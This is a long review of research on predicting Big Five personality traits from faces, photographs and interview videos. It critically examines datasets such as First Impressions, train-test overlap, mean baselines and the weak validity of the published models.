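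BU-NKU's winning system focused mainly on the face. The team retrained another group's face-recognition network on more than 30,000 photographs labeled with emotions. It ran this network on the face in every frame and summarized the results over the clip, for example by their average and whether they rose or fell. A second set of facial features captured changes in texture and movement. The team also ran an object-recognition network on the first frame to capture the scene, and used a standard toolkit to measure qualities of the sound such as pitch and loudness.

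One model predicted traits from the face, and another from the sound and scene together. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, combined their predictions. On the validation clips, which developers use for tuning, the face model averaged 0.914, the sound-and-scene model 0.905, and the combination 0.917. Sound alone scored 0.900 and the scene alone 0.891, but the scene image also contained the speaker, which may have raised that score.

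In the high-or-low test, the face and scene from the first frame alone gave the right answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the full system, which used every frame and the sound. One still picture therefore provided nearly four-fifths of the full system's advantage over chance. The workers who supplied the labels had watched whole clips, but much of what they reacted to was apparently visible in the first frame or correlated with something that was.

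Developers have since tried to stop one input from dominating. In *Multimodal Video-based Apparent Personality Recognition Using Long Short-Term Memory*, Aslan and Güdükbay (2019) trained four separate networks for the face, surroundings, sound and words before joining them, because they thought a system trained all at once might rely on its strongest input and neglect the others. They reported the best average score up to that time.

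### The same people in training and testing

The organizers cut up to six clips from each YouTube video, then split the clips without keeping those from the same video together. Escalante and colleagues found that 84% of the test clips share a source video with at least one training clip. A random split would give the same percentage, given the organizers' reported number of clips per video and the 60% of clips that went to training.

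*Background Hardly Matters* (2019), a study of what such networks respond to, puts the overlap between the test and training data at 83% and argues that the test is therefore not independent. Escalante and colleagues reply that the clips come from different moments of a video, so the pose, camera and behavior can change. But the face and voice stay the same, and the clothes and room usually do too.

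The overlap matters because clips from the same video have similar labels, with a standard deviation within a video of about 0.07. Suppose a program recognizes each video and repeats the average label of its training clips. A rough calculation from that standard deviation gives an average error between 0.075 and 0.09 on the overlapping clips, depending on how the researchers computed the standard deviation. The 2017 winner's average error on the whole test set was 0.083. In principle, then, a program could get "91% accuracy" on most of the test by recognizing videos.

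The competition systems may not have worked this way. Nobody designed them to identify videos, and a network that learns general cues, such as smiling, would also do well on familiar speakers. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the published scores. Escalante and colleagues could have reported results for the 16% of test clips with no partner in the training set, but they give only the combined score.

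The organizers know which channel most of the videos came from, so keeping each person's clips on one side of the train-test split would take little work. Until someone does this, the usual score is weak evidence of how well the software would work on people who aren't in the training data, such as an employer's job applicants. The score for new people is probably lower than 0.91, but we can't tell from these results how much lower.

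### Scores have barely moved since 2017

The 2016 winner scored 0.913. The organizers' forum post *Final Ranking Leaderboard & Paper Writing* (vponcel, 2016) lists top scores of 0.913, 0.912 and 0.9103 for a second round that summer. BU-NKU won that round too, and scored 0.917 a year later.

Kong and colleagues reported 0.916 in 2025 and described it as the best result for systems that use picture and sound. Their comparison includes the 2016 winner and seven other systems but omits the 2017 winner, which averaged slightly higher (0.9172) and beat their system on four of the five traits. The 2017 system also used the scene, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but eight years of new network designs brought no visible improvement. A 2022 system in their table scored 0.891, so its error was only about 8% lower than the mean baseline's.

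Kong and colleagues give no mean baseline, and adding one changes how another of their results looks. They tested what happens when the sound or picture is missing or full of noise, and their training method raised the average score across six such cases from 0.766 to 0.886. Predicting the average trait scores for everyone gets about 0.881, so with one input damaged, the improved system did hardly better on average than a program that doesn't use the video.

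The reason progress stopped is less clear. Some of the remaining error must come from noise in the labels, which no software can predict. The different systems also seem to have made similar mistakes in 2016. Combining predictions usually helps when their errors are independent, but when Ponce-López and colleagues took the median of all nine teams' predictions, the result was no better than the best team's. That would fit a limit set more by the data than by the network designs, though nobody has established where that limit is.

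### General-purpose AI models

The newest tests use large multimodal models, which accept images as well as text and were not trained specifically on these labels. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,104 First Impressions clips. Each model rated the speakers on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and the study counted exact matches with the original labels, converted to the same levels. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched 64.1% of the labels, compared with 56.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 50.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

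The results table lists random guessing, at 20%, as a baseline. Answering "medium" every time is a much tougher baseline, because 47.5% of the labels are medium. Eight of the 27 models did worse than that, and several others beat it by only one or two percentage points.

Always answering "medium" would miss by 0.57 levels on average. Gemini 3 Flash missed by 0.42, about 26% less. That is close to the 2017 winner's 30% reduction on the finer scale, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Only about a third of the models had a clearly lower average error than always answering "medium".

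Gemini 3 Flash's result is the best evidence here that software can predict strangers' impressions of people it has not been trained on. The researchers gave the models no training clips, so overlap between training and test clips can't explain the result. However, the dataset has been public since 2016, so a model may have seen some of its videos or labels during its original training. Models released since that test may do better.

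Kang and colleagues also tested the models on what happened in the clips, using multiple-choice questions written with help from AI models and human reviewers. The questions covered details such as when a speaker's expression changed or which gesture appeared in part of the picture. Among the clips for which a model had matched at least three of the five trait labels, the average model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly for 51% of clips. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 17%.

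They call this the "prejudice gap" and argue that the models often reach the right rating for the wrong reason. The evidence only partly supports that, because a person can form a fair impression of someone's manner without remembering exactly when an eyebrow moved, and a model that often answers "medium" will sometimes match three labels by luck. The "right" rating here is only the impression of online workers, so a model that shared their prejudices would score better.

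## Still photographs: how well faces predict questionnaire scores

Software trained on First Impressions learns what strangers think of a speaker. Other studies test whether a picture also reveals how people describe themselves. Psychologists tried this with human judges before anyone trained a network to do it, and judges shown plain photographs do little better than guessing. The largest neural network study of the question did somewhat better, with predictions that correlate with people's questionnaire answers at 0.24 on average.

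### What strangers can tell from a photograph

In the usual experiment, one group of volunteers fills in a Big Five questionnaire and poses for photographs. A second group, who have never met them, rates their personalities from the pictures. If faces carry information about personality, the ratings should correlate with the questionnaire scores.

*Personality judgments from natural and composite facial images* (Penton-Voak, Pound and colleagues, 2006) reported a weak link between personality ratings made from photographs and questionnaire scores, and presented it as evidence for a "kernel of truth" in first impressions. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) later collected effect sizes from this and similar studies. For Penton-Voak's 294 photographs, each rated by ten people, it lists correlations of 0.24 for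 extraversion, 0.18 for openness, 0.17 for neuroticism, and close to zero for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

Observers judge personality more accurately when a photograph shows more than a neutral face. In *Personality Judgments Based on Physical Appearance*, Naumann, Vazire and colleagues (2009) used full-body photographs. When everyone had the same posture and expression, extraversion was the only Big Five trait that observers judged accurately. When people posed as they liked, the accuracy correlation rose from -0.11 to 0.20 for agreeableness and from 0.17 to 0.35 for openness. Because people chose their own poses, this is weak evidence that the face itself reveals personality.

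Many early studies had fewer than 50 judges or fewer than 50 photographs, and their results conflicted on which traits people could judge. *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reported two larger experiments. In the first, 223 students at a Dutch university rated photographs of 140 women from a German university, who had posed with a neutral expression against a white background. The most accurate judge won a €50 voucher. The ratings had no detectable relationship with the women's questionnaire scores on any of the five traits. Even when the ratings of about 32 judges per face were averaged, the correlations ranged only from -0.08 for extraversion to 0.09 for conscientiousness.

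To make the task easier in the second experiment, Jaeger and colleagues showed 423 Americans pairs of photographs and asked which person was more extraverted. They chose extraversion because earlier studies had found it the easiest trait to judge. The judges were right 51.1% of the time, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03, and did no better when the two people's extraversion scores were far apart. On average they expected to be right 63% of the time, and more confident judges were no more accurate.

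These experiments are good evidence about neutral photographs of young adults, but weaker evidence about pictures that people take or choose themselves, which can carry other clues. In *Recognising faces but not traits* (2019), 792 people judged personality from 50 photographs more accurately than chance, though accuracy varied. Those who were good at remembering faces were no better at this.

Results are similar for trustworthiness, which isn't one of the Big Five but overlaps with agreeableness. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2021), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, reports a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people's faces look and how trustworthy they are, enough to rank 54% of random pairs correctly. A second analysis, which tested whether judges beat chance, found a larger effect of 0.27. But judges can beat chance consistently and still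 be right only slightly more than half the time, and the meta-analysis calls the accuracy "unlikely to be of practical utility". Sutherland and Young (2022) likewise describe impressions from faces as having "at best only limited accuracy".

Jacques Junior and colleagues cite research by Olivola and Todorov in which people judging faces were generally less accurate than if they had ignored appearance. If 70% of a group are married, for example, someone who always answers "married" is right 70% of the time. A judge who changes some of those answers on weak hunches about faces will probably do worse.

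First impressions may feel reliable because other people share them. In *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces*, Sutherland, Rowley and colleagues (2015) had ten people rate each of 1,000 photographs from the internet on each trait. The raters agreed reasonably well with one another and relied mostly on signs of approachability, such as smiling. Their ratings of extraversion, agreeableness, openness and emotional stability were also strongly correlated (0.69 to 0.85), so the four ratings largely reflected a single judgment.

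### Why blended faces give larger effects

Much of the evidence that faces carry some accurate information about personality comes from blended faces. Researchers average photographs of a trait's highest scorers into one face and its lowest scorers into another, then ask judges to tell the two apart. *The Influence of Facial Signals on the Automatic Imitation of Hand Actions* describes merging photographs of the 15 people with the highest agreeableness scores. *The role of serotonin in personality inference* used blends that Kramer and Ward had made from women's faces. Judges saw the high-scoring and low-scoring blends side by side with a prompt such as "More prone to mood swings".

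Kachur and colleagues collected correlations showing that some of these experiments produced far larger effects than ordinary photographs did. They calculated some of the correlations themselves, so comparisons between studies are approximate.

| Study | What judges saw | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penton-Voak | Single photographs | 0.24 | -0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
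| Naumann | Full body, fixed pose | 0.39 | -0.11 | -0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Naumann | Full body, free pose | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Penton-Voak | Blended faces | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Kramer and Ward | Blended faces | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.28 | -0.11 |
| Little and Perrett | Blended faces | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Blending enlarges the effect because it cancels out most of the differences between individual faces. Suppose a trait correlates at only 0.10 with a visible feature, such as how far the corners of the mouth turn up, and a judge reads that feature perfectly. Given two random people, the judge would pick the one who scores higher on the trait 53% of the time.

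Now suppose researchers measure 150 people and keep the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers. The two groups are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on the trait, so they differ by about 0.35 standard deviations on the facial feature. A judge shown one person from each group would pick the higher scorer about 60% of the time. Blending each group's 15 faces into one shrinks the variation between faces almost fourfold (by the square root of 15) and leaves the gap unchanged, so a judge comparing the two blends would be right about 83% of the time. The judge now looks skilled even though the link between face and trait is as weak as before.

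Blending also preserves chance differences between the groups. If three of the 15 high scorers happen to have round faces and none of the low scorers do, the high blend will be slightly rounder. Judges who associate round faces with kindness will then agree on an answer, but whether it is right will depend on chance. Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this, because they all look at the same few blends. Kachur and colleagues count 20 blended faces in each of the three studies, or about four per trait.

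The results are mixed, as one would expect if luck played a large part. Little and Perrett (2007), in *Using composite images to assess accuracy in personality attribution to faces*, found that judges did best on conscientiousness and extraversion. After controlling for attractiveness, Penton-Voak and colleagues found some accuracy for agreeableness, extraversion and, for men's faces only, emotional stability. Alper, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an attempt to replicate such studies with large groups. According to Jaeger and colleagues, its results for extraversion were inconsistent.

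Researchers in Japan blended the faces of people high and low in the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *Men with high dark triad personality traits can accurately infer dark triad* reports that judges did well on women's faces and worse than chance on men's. A below-chance result is unsurprising if judges respond in the same way to an accidental difference between two blends, but it makes little sense as a measure of skill.

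### A network trained on volunteers' own answers

Kachur and colleagues used software instead of human judges. They advertised on social networks for volunteers, offering a free personality report in return. The volunteers filled in a 75-item Russian-language questionnaire, with 15 items for each trait, and uploaded photographs of themselves. The researchers asked them to look straight at the camera in good light, with a neutral expression and no makeup.

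Of the 25,202 people who took part, 12,447 remained after screening. The team dropped about 6,400 people whose answers were incomplete, careless or apparently random, and a similar number who had no usable photograph. Software rejected pictures of celebrities, faces turned too far from the camera and faces showing emotion, and staff removed obvious fakes by hand. This left 31,367 of 77,346 photographs. The results therefore apply to people who answer carefully and supply a clear, neutral picture. Most participants were white, and all were Russian-speaking adults.

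The system has two networks. The team trained the first on about two million photographs from the internet to tell faces apart. It turns a face into 128 numbers that stay nearly the same across different pictures of one person. The second network turns these numbers into five trait scores. The researchers trained it on the questionnaire scores of 11,202 participants, separately for men and women, then tested it on the remaining 10% of participants, 505 men and 740 women.

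In the First Impressions collection, most test clips share a source video with a training clip. Kachur and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each person's photographs in only one group, since the numbers of people and photographs in their training and test groups add up to the totals. However, they describe no separate group for tuning the network. If they used the test group to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the published correlations are somewhat too high.

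Three of the five authors, including Kachur, worked for the company that supplied the data, and two of the three designed and trained the networks. The paper lists their affiliations as AIPictor in Moscow and BestFitMe in London. Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs* describes BestFitMe as a Russian-British start-up. Because the company stood to gain from a positive result, independent testing is more important, though the result may still be right.

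### What a correlation of 0.24 is worth

The correlations between the predicted scores and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. The errors in the table are in standard deviations.

| Trait | Correlation, men | Correlation, women | Average error, men | Average error, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
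| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The mean correlation of 0.243 corresponds to about 6% of shared variance. Using Dunlap's formula, Kachur and colleagues calculate that the software correctly ranks two randomly chosen people on a trait 58% of the time. Its best result is 62%, for conscientiousness in men.

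Suppose a company uses the software to pick the fifth of a large group with the highest predicted scores on a trait. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Because predicted and questionnaire scores correlate at 0.243, the people picked would average 1.40 × 0.243 = 0.34 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire, compared with 1.40 if the company picked by the questionnaire itself. About 36% of the people picked with the software would be below average on the trait.

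Kachur and colleagues accept that the method "can hardly replace traditional personality measures" and suggest using it for large numbers of decisions where speed matters more than accuracy, such as recommending products. They also suggest using it to help people choose romantic partners, which is a much worse fit because people make few such choices and care a great deal about each one.

### Errors larger than the mean baseline's

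If scores follow a bell curve, predicting the average score for everyone gives an average error of about 0.80 standard deviations. The software's errors were larger, from 0.89 to 1.04. Kachur and colleagues compared them with the errors from random scores, 1.07 to 1.17, which is a much weaker baseline.

The cause is how they scaled the predictions. They converted the questionnaire scores and the predicted scores to standard deviations from the average, which gave both the same spread. For two sets of scores on this scale, the average squared error is

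1 + 1 − 2r = 2 − 2r

When the questionnaire scores and predictions are both standardized, the average squared error is 1 + 1 − 2r, where the two 1s are the average squares of the scores and the predictions, and r is the average of their products. Predicting the mean for everyone gives an average squared error of 1, so standardized predictions do better only if r is above 0.5. For conscientiousness in men, r = 0.36 gives a squared error of 1.28, whose square root is 1.13. Kachur and colleagues report the same root mean square error, and the formula also matches their other results.

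The remedy is to multiply each prediction by r, which shrinks it toward the average. If the software puts a man's conscientiousness 2 standard deviations above average and r is 0.36, the best estimate of his questionnaire score is only 0.72 above. The average squared error then becomes 1 − r², which is below 1 whenever there is any correlation. At r = 0.243, the average absolute error would be about 0.77, compared with 0.80 from guessing the average for everyone, a 3% improvement.

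Shrinking the scores toward the average doesn't change anyone's rank, so the correlations and the 58% figure stay the same. But it does change what an individual's score means. A man whose report puts him in the top 2% for conscientiousness would, on the best estimate, be more conscientious than about three-quarters of men.

### Do the five scores measure five traits?

The software scores different photographs of the same person fairly consistently. Differences between people accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in its scores, and differences between photographs of the same person accounted for the rest. This consistency is partly by design, since the first network learned to produce similar numbers for every picture of one face. Each person may also have taken their pictures on the same day with the same phone.

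Construct validity is a bigger problem. Kachur and colleagues correlate every predicted score with every questionnaire score in their supplementary tables. These are the figures for men, with correlations between matching traits in bold.

| Predicted score | Agreeableness (questionnaire) | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **0.21** | 0.27 | 0.10 | -0.10 | -0.12 |
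| Conscientiousness | 0.15 | **0.36** | 0.17 | -0.22 | -0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.16 | **0.19** | -0.14 | -0.14 |
| Neuroticism | -0.08 | -0.18 | -0.12 | **0.21** | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.03 | -0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 | **0.19** |

The predicted agreeableness score matches conscientiousness better than it matches agreeableness, for both men and women. For men, the predicted conscientiousness score indicates neuroticism and openness at least as well as the predicted scores for those traits do.

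Some overlap is normal because the traits are correlated. Men's self-ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.41. If the software picked up conscientiousness only through agreeableness, predicted agreeableness should correlate with conscientiousness at about 0.21 × 0.41, or 0.09, but the actual correlation is three times as high.

Across both sexes, the absolute correlation averages 0.24 for matching traits and 0.14 for mismatched ones. When Soto and John compared students' self-reports with descriptions by people who knew them, the averages were 0.56 and 0.11, so friends and partners distinguished the traits far better than the software does.

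The predicted scores also misrepresent how openness and agreeableness are related. In the questionnaires, more open people tended to be slightly more agreeable, but in the software's scores they tended to be less agreeable. The correlation changed from 0.201 to -0.315 for men and from 0.234 to -0.239 for women. An employer using these scores to compare applicants would see a trade-off between the two traits that doesn't exist in people's own answers. This could happen if the software responded to something visible, perhaps age, that goes with higher agreeableness and lower openness.

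For women, predicted neuroticism and predicted conscientiousness correlate at -0.77, compared with -0.51 in the questionnaires. The two predicted scores share about 60% of their variance, so they carry much of the same information. Kachur and colleagues suggest that either a single general factor with a biological basis underlies all personality traits, or some photographs are better than others, which would shift several scores together. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but the second needs fewer assumptions.

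### Is the software better than a stranger?

Kachur and colleagues conclude that their network outperforms the average person meeting someone for the first time. They rely on a 2007 meta-analysis by Connolly and colleagues, in which strangers' ratings correlated with self-reports at between -0.01 and 0.29, depending on the trait. The network's average of 0.243 is near the top of that range, so it plausibly does better than one stranger judging all five traits. Strangers did about as well as the network on the trait they judge best, presumably extraversion.

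The comparison is also indirect, because the strangers judged different people under different conditions. No human judges in the study rated the photographs of the 1,245 test participants, which would have been a direct test. A single untrained stranger is a weak benchmark for a network that learned from 11,202 people's answers and averaged its scores over two or three photographs per person.

Groups of human judges can do better than the network on extraversion and openness. In Naumann's study, six observers per photograph reached correlations of 0.42 for extraversion and 0.35 for openness when people posed freely, while the network never exceeded 0.27 and 0.19. The humans had an advantage in this comparison, because they saw the whole body and the researchers checked their ratings against reports from friends as well as self-reports. On conscientiousness, the network's correlations of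 0.34 and 0.36 are more than twice 0.16, the best human result that Kachur and colleagues list for ordinary photographs.

With neutral faces, the software seems to have an advantage. Its correlations for extraversion imply that it orders 56% of male pairs and 59% of female pairs correctly, while Jaeger's judges were right 51.1% of the time. But Jaeger's photographs all had the same lighting and background, while the Russian volunteers took or chose their own, so part of the software's advantage may come from other features of the picture instead of the face.

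### Other attempts to predict questionnaire scores

Other teams have had less success. Kachur and colleagues summarize a 2017 study by Hu and colleagues, who used detailed 3D scans of faces taken under controlled conditions. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 for 405 men and from -0.06 to 0.11, close to zero, for 429 women. Kachur's network, by contrast, did better on women than on men for most traits. If face shape were the main source of information, both methods would probably do better on the same sex.

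*Interpretation of Appearance* reports that predicting personality traits from facial features was "unsuccessful", apart from a few subtle links. The same researchers predicted first impressions more successfully. They produced faces meant to look as friendly or adventurous as possible, for example, and in most cases 116 people picked out the intended face more often than chance.

An independent test of Kachur's network would be valuable, partly because a later study of people's careers reuses the model. The team published the predicted and questionnaire scores for the test group, so outsiders can recheck the statistics. They did not publish the photographs, because the participants had not agreed to their release. Another team would therefore need access to the network and a new group of volunteers, ideally from outside the Russian-speaking world.

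## Video: how well recorded behaviour predicts questionnaire scores

In one of the most thorough tests so far, software trained on recorded job interviews predicted questionnaire scores less well than Kachur and colleagues' photograph network, even though a recording contains much more information than a photograph. The software's predictions correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at only about 0.10, compared with an average of 0.24 for the photograph network. When the same researchers trained software on raters' impressions instead, it predicted those impressions fairly well. Most studies that reported higher correlations with questionnaire scores either asked people about the traits directly or had very few participants.

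### What a recording adds

A photograph captures one expression, while a recording also shows how often someone smiles, how much the smile varies, whether their head moves, how they sound and what they say.

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues turned interviewees' facial movements, voices and words into numbers. One program estimated the strength of 19 facial action units, which are standard codes for the movements of particular muscles. Action unit 12, for example, raises the corners of the mouth. The researchers summarized each movement over the whole interview and measured which movements tended to occur together, since a genuine smile also involves the muscles around the eyes. A second program measured pitch, loudness, speech rate and hoarseness. The researchers also counted the words and two-word phrases in each transcript, along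 with categories such as words about anxiety.

This method excludes clothes, hair and the room, which a network trained on whole pictures can use. It therefore avoids some of the confounds in photographs and better tests whether behavior reveals personality.

### Raters' impressions and people's own answers

Hickman and colleagues collected mock interviews from 324 online workers and two groups of students, one of 432 and one of 317. Each group answered different questions, such as "Please tell us about a time you demonstrated leadership". Most participants also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Three to seven raters with one or two hours of training watched each person's videos and rated the same traits on a ten-item form.

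The researchers trained separate models on the two kinds of label. They divided each group into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. They chose each model's settings using only the nine training parts, so the people in the test set did not influence that choice.

Predictions from the models trained on raters' scores correlated with those scores at 0.41 on average. Predictions from the models trained on questionnaires correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.10, enough to put two random people in the right order 53% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the smaller number of people with usable questionnaires, especially among the online workers, but the gap was about as wide among the 432 students, 382 of whom had usable questionnaires.

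| Trait | Software and raters | Software and questionnaire | Raters and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The raters and the software judged from the same few minutes of behavior, whereas the questionnaire asked about behavior in the rest of the person's life. The raters' scores (last column) correlated with the questionnaires at only 0.21 on average, so software that copied the raters perfectly would do no better.

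Conscientiousness is the most awkward case for employers, who have good reason to care about it. The software could partly reproduce the raters' judgments of who was organized and reliable, but those judgments were almost unrelated to how people described themselves. Kachur's photograph network, by contrast, predicted conscientiousness better than it predicted any other trait, with correlations of about 0.35. The two studies sampled different people, so they are hard to compare directly. Still, it would be strange for a posed photograph to reveal self-reported conscientiousness better than several minutes of talking, unless the photographs carried information about something else, such as age.

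Self-reports have weaknesses too, since job applicants have a reason to describe themselves favorably. Hickman and colleagues suggest that employers who want to avoid this problem should prefer models trained on raters' scores. That is reasonable if the employer treats the result as a rater's impression.

### Questions that ask about the trait

Among studies with fairly large samples, *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) predicted self-reports best. Its software analysed the words, facial expressions and voices of 710 people answering eight questions aimed at extraversion and conscientiousness. The predictions explained 32% of the variance in observers' ratings of the two traits and 12% of the variance in self-reports (correlations of roughly 0.57 and 0.35). Observers' ratings were again much easier to predict, but the correlation with self-reports was far above Hickman's 0.10.

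The choice of questions probably explains some of the improvement. According to trait activation theory, a trait shows only in situations that call for it, so people describing a holiday are unlikely to reveal how tidy they are. As the theory predicts, the software explained more variance when people answered questions relevant to the trait.

In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) published a collection of interviews built on the same theory. They recruited 646 American adults to apply for a fictitious management traineeship. Each participant recorded six answers, with one attempt at each, and filled in a 100-item questionnaire for HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. Trained psychologists also rated the recordings. For the conscientiousness question, participants had to recall times when their work or workspace was untidy,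 and say how typical this was of them and why.

This is very close to a questionnaire item spoken aloud. Someone who replies that their desk is always a mess has more or less given their questionnaire answer. A good match between the recording and the questionnaire may therefore show only that people describe themselves consistently, not that their face or voice reveals their personality. Applicants could therefore also flatter themselves in the interview, just as they could on the form. Hickman and colleagues point out that nobody knows how easily people can fake an automated interview.

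### Face, voice and words

In Hickman's models trained on raters' scores, words usually had the most weight. They accounted for more than 80% of it for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, and 54% for conscientiousness, where facial and head movements accounted for only 9%. Extraversion was the exception, with 38% for the voice, 34% for words and 28% for the face and head. These weights are only a rough guide, because the share for words in extraversion ranged from 17.5% in one group of interviews to 60% in another.

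The cues make sense. Talking more, faster and louder and varying one's smile all raised the extraversion score in all three groups, and phrases containing "help" raised agreeableness. But a higher word count also raised conscientiousness, so applicants could score higher on that trait simply by talking more. This may be one reason the software had trouble separating conscientiousness from extraversion. In one test, its scores for the two traits correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.27 for the raters' scores.

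Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared the sources more directly in *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* by giving the software one at a time. Their sample was 644 people from what appears to be the same collection of traineeship interviews. The labels were the trained raters' scores, so the study doesn't directly test how well the software predicts questionnaire scores. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn facial movements into written descriptions, then trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.1, to score each person from those descriptions and the transcript. The table shows averages over four traits for the 130 people in the test group.

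| What the software received | Correlation with raters | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Facial movements as numbers | 0.08 | 0.242 |
| Video frames (three networks) | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.293 to 0.811 |
| Words, older language model | 0.17 | 0.217 |
| Descriptions of the face, Llama | not reported | 0.254 |
| Words, Llama | not reported | 0.157 |
| Descriptions of the face and words, Llama | 0.60 | 0.140 |

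Zhang and colleagues give no mean baseline, but their results put an upper limit on the error from guessing the test group's average for everyone. That error equals the variance of the labels. Predictions that correlate with the labels at r cannot have an average squared error below (1 − r²) times the variance, so the variance can be at most the error divided by (1 − r²). For extraversion, the full system's error of 0.138 and correlation of 0.726 give a limit of 0.29. The limit averages 0.23 across the four traits, and every face-only system in the table had a larger error than that.

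Adding the face to the words helped a little. Zhang and colleagues stress that their full system's error was 14% to 49% lower, depending on the trait, than that of the best system with a single input, but that comparison is with the older language model. The improvement over Llama with the words alone was about 11%, and the words alone did better on agreeableness. The gain also depended on describing the face in short bursts of seven frames. With nine frames, the average error rose to 0.166, worse than with no facial information. With only 130 test people, a difference this small could be luck.

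*AVI-Personality* reports a similar pattern, with systems that combine several sources only modestly more accurate than systems that use text. On First Impressions, words were nearly useless and most of the predictive accuracy came from images. The software has improved since then, but the material is also very different. Interviewees answering a question about their messy workspace reveal much more about how organized they are than YouTubers do when talking about makeup.

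### New questions and second interviews

Some companies that sell automated interviews let employers write their own questions, so it matters whether a model still works when the questions change. Hickman and colleagues tested this by applying the models from each group to the other two. For models trained on raters' scores, the average correlation fell only from 0.41 to 0.37. The correlation for extraversion barely changed, at 0.64, but the one for agreeableness fell to 0.26. For models trained on questionnaire scores, the average fell from 0.10 to 0.07. Two of the three groups were students at the same university, so the test is better evidence of how the models handle new questions than of how they handle new kinds of people.

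Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem with language models in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*. Their system writes a description of each interview, finds similar people in a different set of interviews that humans have already rated, gives those examples to three language models, and averages their scores. They tested it on two collections of interviews, using rated examples from one to score the other. Squared error was 44% lower than with the best method that used no rated examples, and 17% lower when the two collections were swapped.

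That doesn't necessarily mean the system got better at telling people apart, because a model also learns from examples how high or low the raters usually score. Predicting on the wrong scale can add a lot of error. In the study of facial movements, an off-the-shelf model given video and text correlated with the raters at 0.55, almost as well as the trained system, but its squared error was eight times as large. The labels in Shan's study were also human ratings, so its results do not show whether questionnaire predictions carry over to new questions.

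Hickman and colleagues had 99 students answer the same questions twice, on average 16 days apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.50 for models trained on raters' judgements and 0.46 for models trained on questionnaires. By comparison, scores on Soto and John's questionnaire correlated at 0.80 over eight weeks. Students may have told different stories the second time, which would change the words that the software counts. An earlier version of the software, which counted categories of words but not individual words and phrases, gave more consistent scores.

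The models trained on questionnaires gave emotional stability scores that were among the most consistent results, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two interviews. They were also among the least useful, because with new people and questions they correlated with the questionnaires at only 0.10. The software was measuring something stable that had little to do with the trait. This could be a person's usual pitch, for example, which changes little in two weeks.

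The researchers also trained models on different groups and compared one model's scores from the first interview with another's from the second. If both models measured the same trait, their scores should agree. For models trained on raters' judgements, the correlation was 0.66 for extraversion and 0.53 for conscientiousness, but only 0.05 for emotional stability. For models trained on questionnaire scores, it was 0.29 for emotional stability and between -0.03 and 0.09 for every other trait, so two models meant to measure self-reported extraversion gave almost unrelated scores.

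*Beyond traditional interviews* reports that its scores were "somewhat stable" over seven months but below the reliability employers should expect of a selection test.

### Long recordings of few people

UDIVA is a dataset of recorded conversations, which are closer to everyday life than interviews with a camera. Zhao and colleagues report that it contains 90.5 hours of video from 188 conversations between pairs of people, with personality scores from the participants and from people who know them. Liao, Song and Gunes tested the same set of systems on UDIVA and First Impressions, and found that most predicted apparent traits more reliably than self-reported ones.

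UDIVA has only 147 participants, each of whom appears in two or three conversations. Recording each person for longer makes the measurements more reliable, but it doesn't show whether a pattern holds for other people. The participants were also between 4 and 84 years old, so software could be detecting differences in age rather than personality.

Small samples cause even more trouble when researchers take many measurements. Cai and Liu (2022), in *Identifying Big Five personality traits based on facial behavior analysis*, filmed people in China talking about their hometown, work and plans. They kept 82 participants, who had each completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. A program tracked 70 points on the face through 30 seconds of video. The analysis used only the face, not voice or words.

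Cai and Liu first looked for simple correlations. Each point gave four measurements (the average and variance of its sideways and vertical movement), making 280 per person and 1,400 possible correlations with the five traits. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.05, one test in twenty comes out significant by chance when there is no real correlation. Chance alone would therefore produce about 70 significant results on average, and they found eight.

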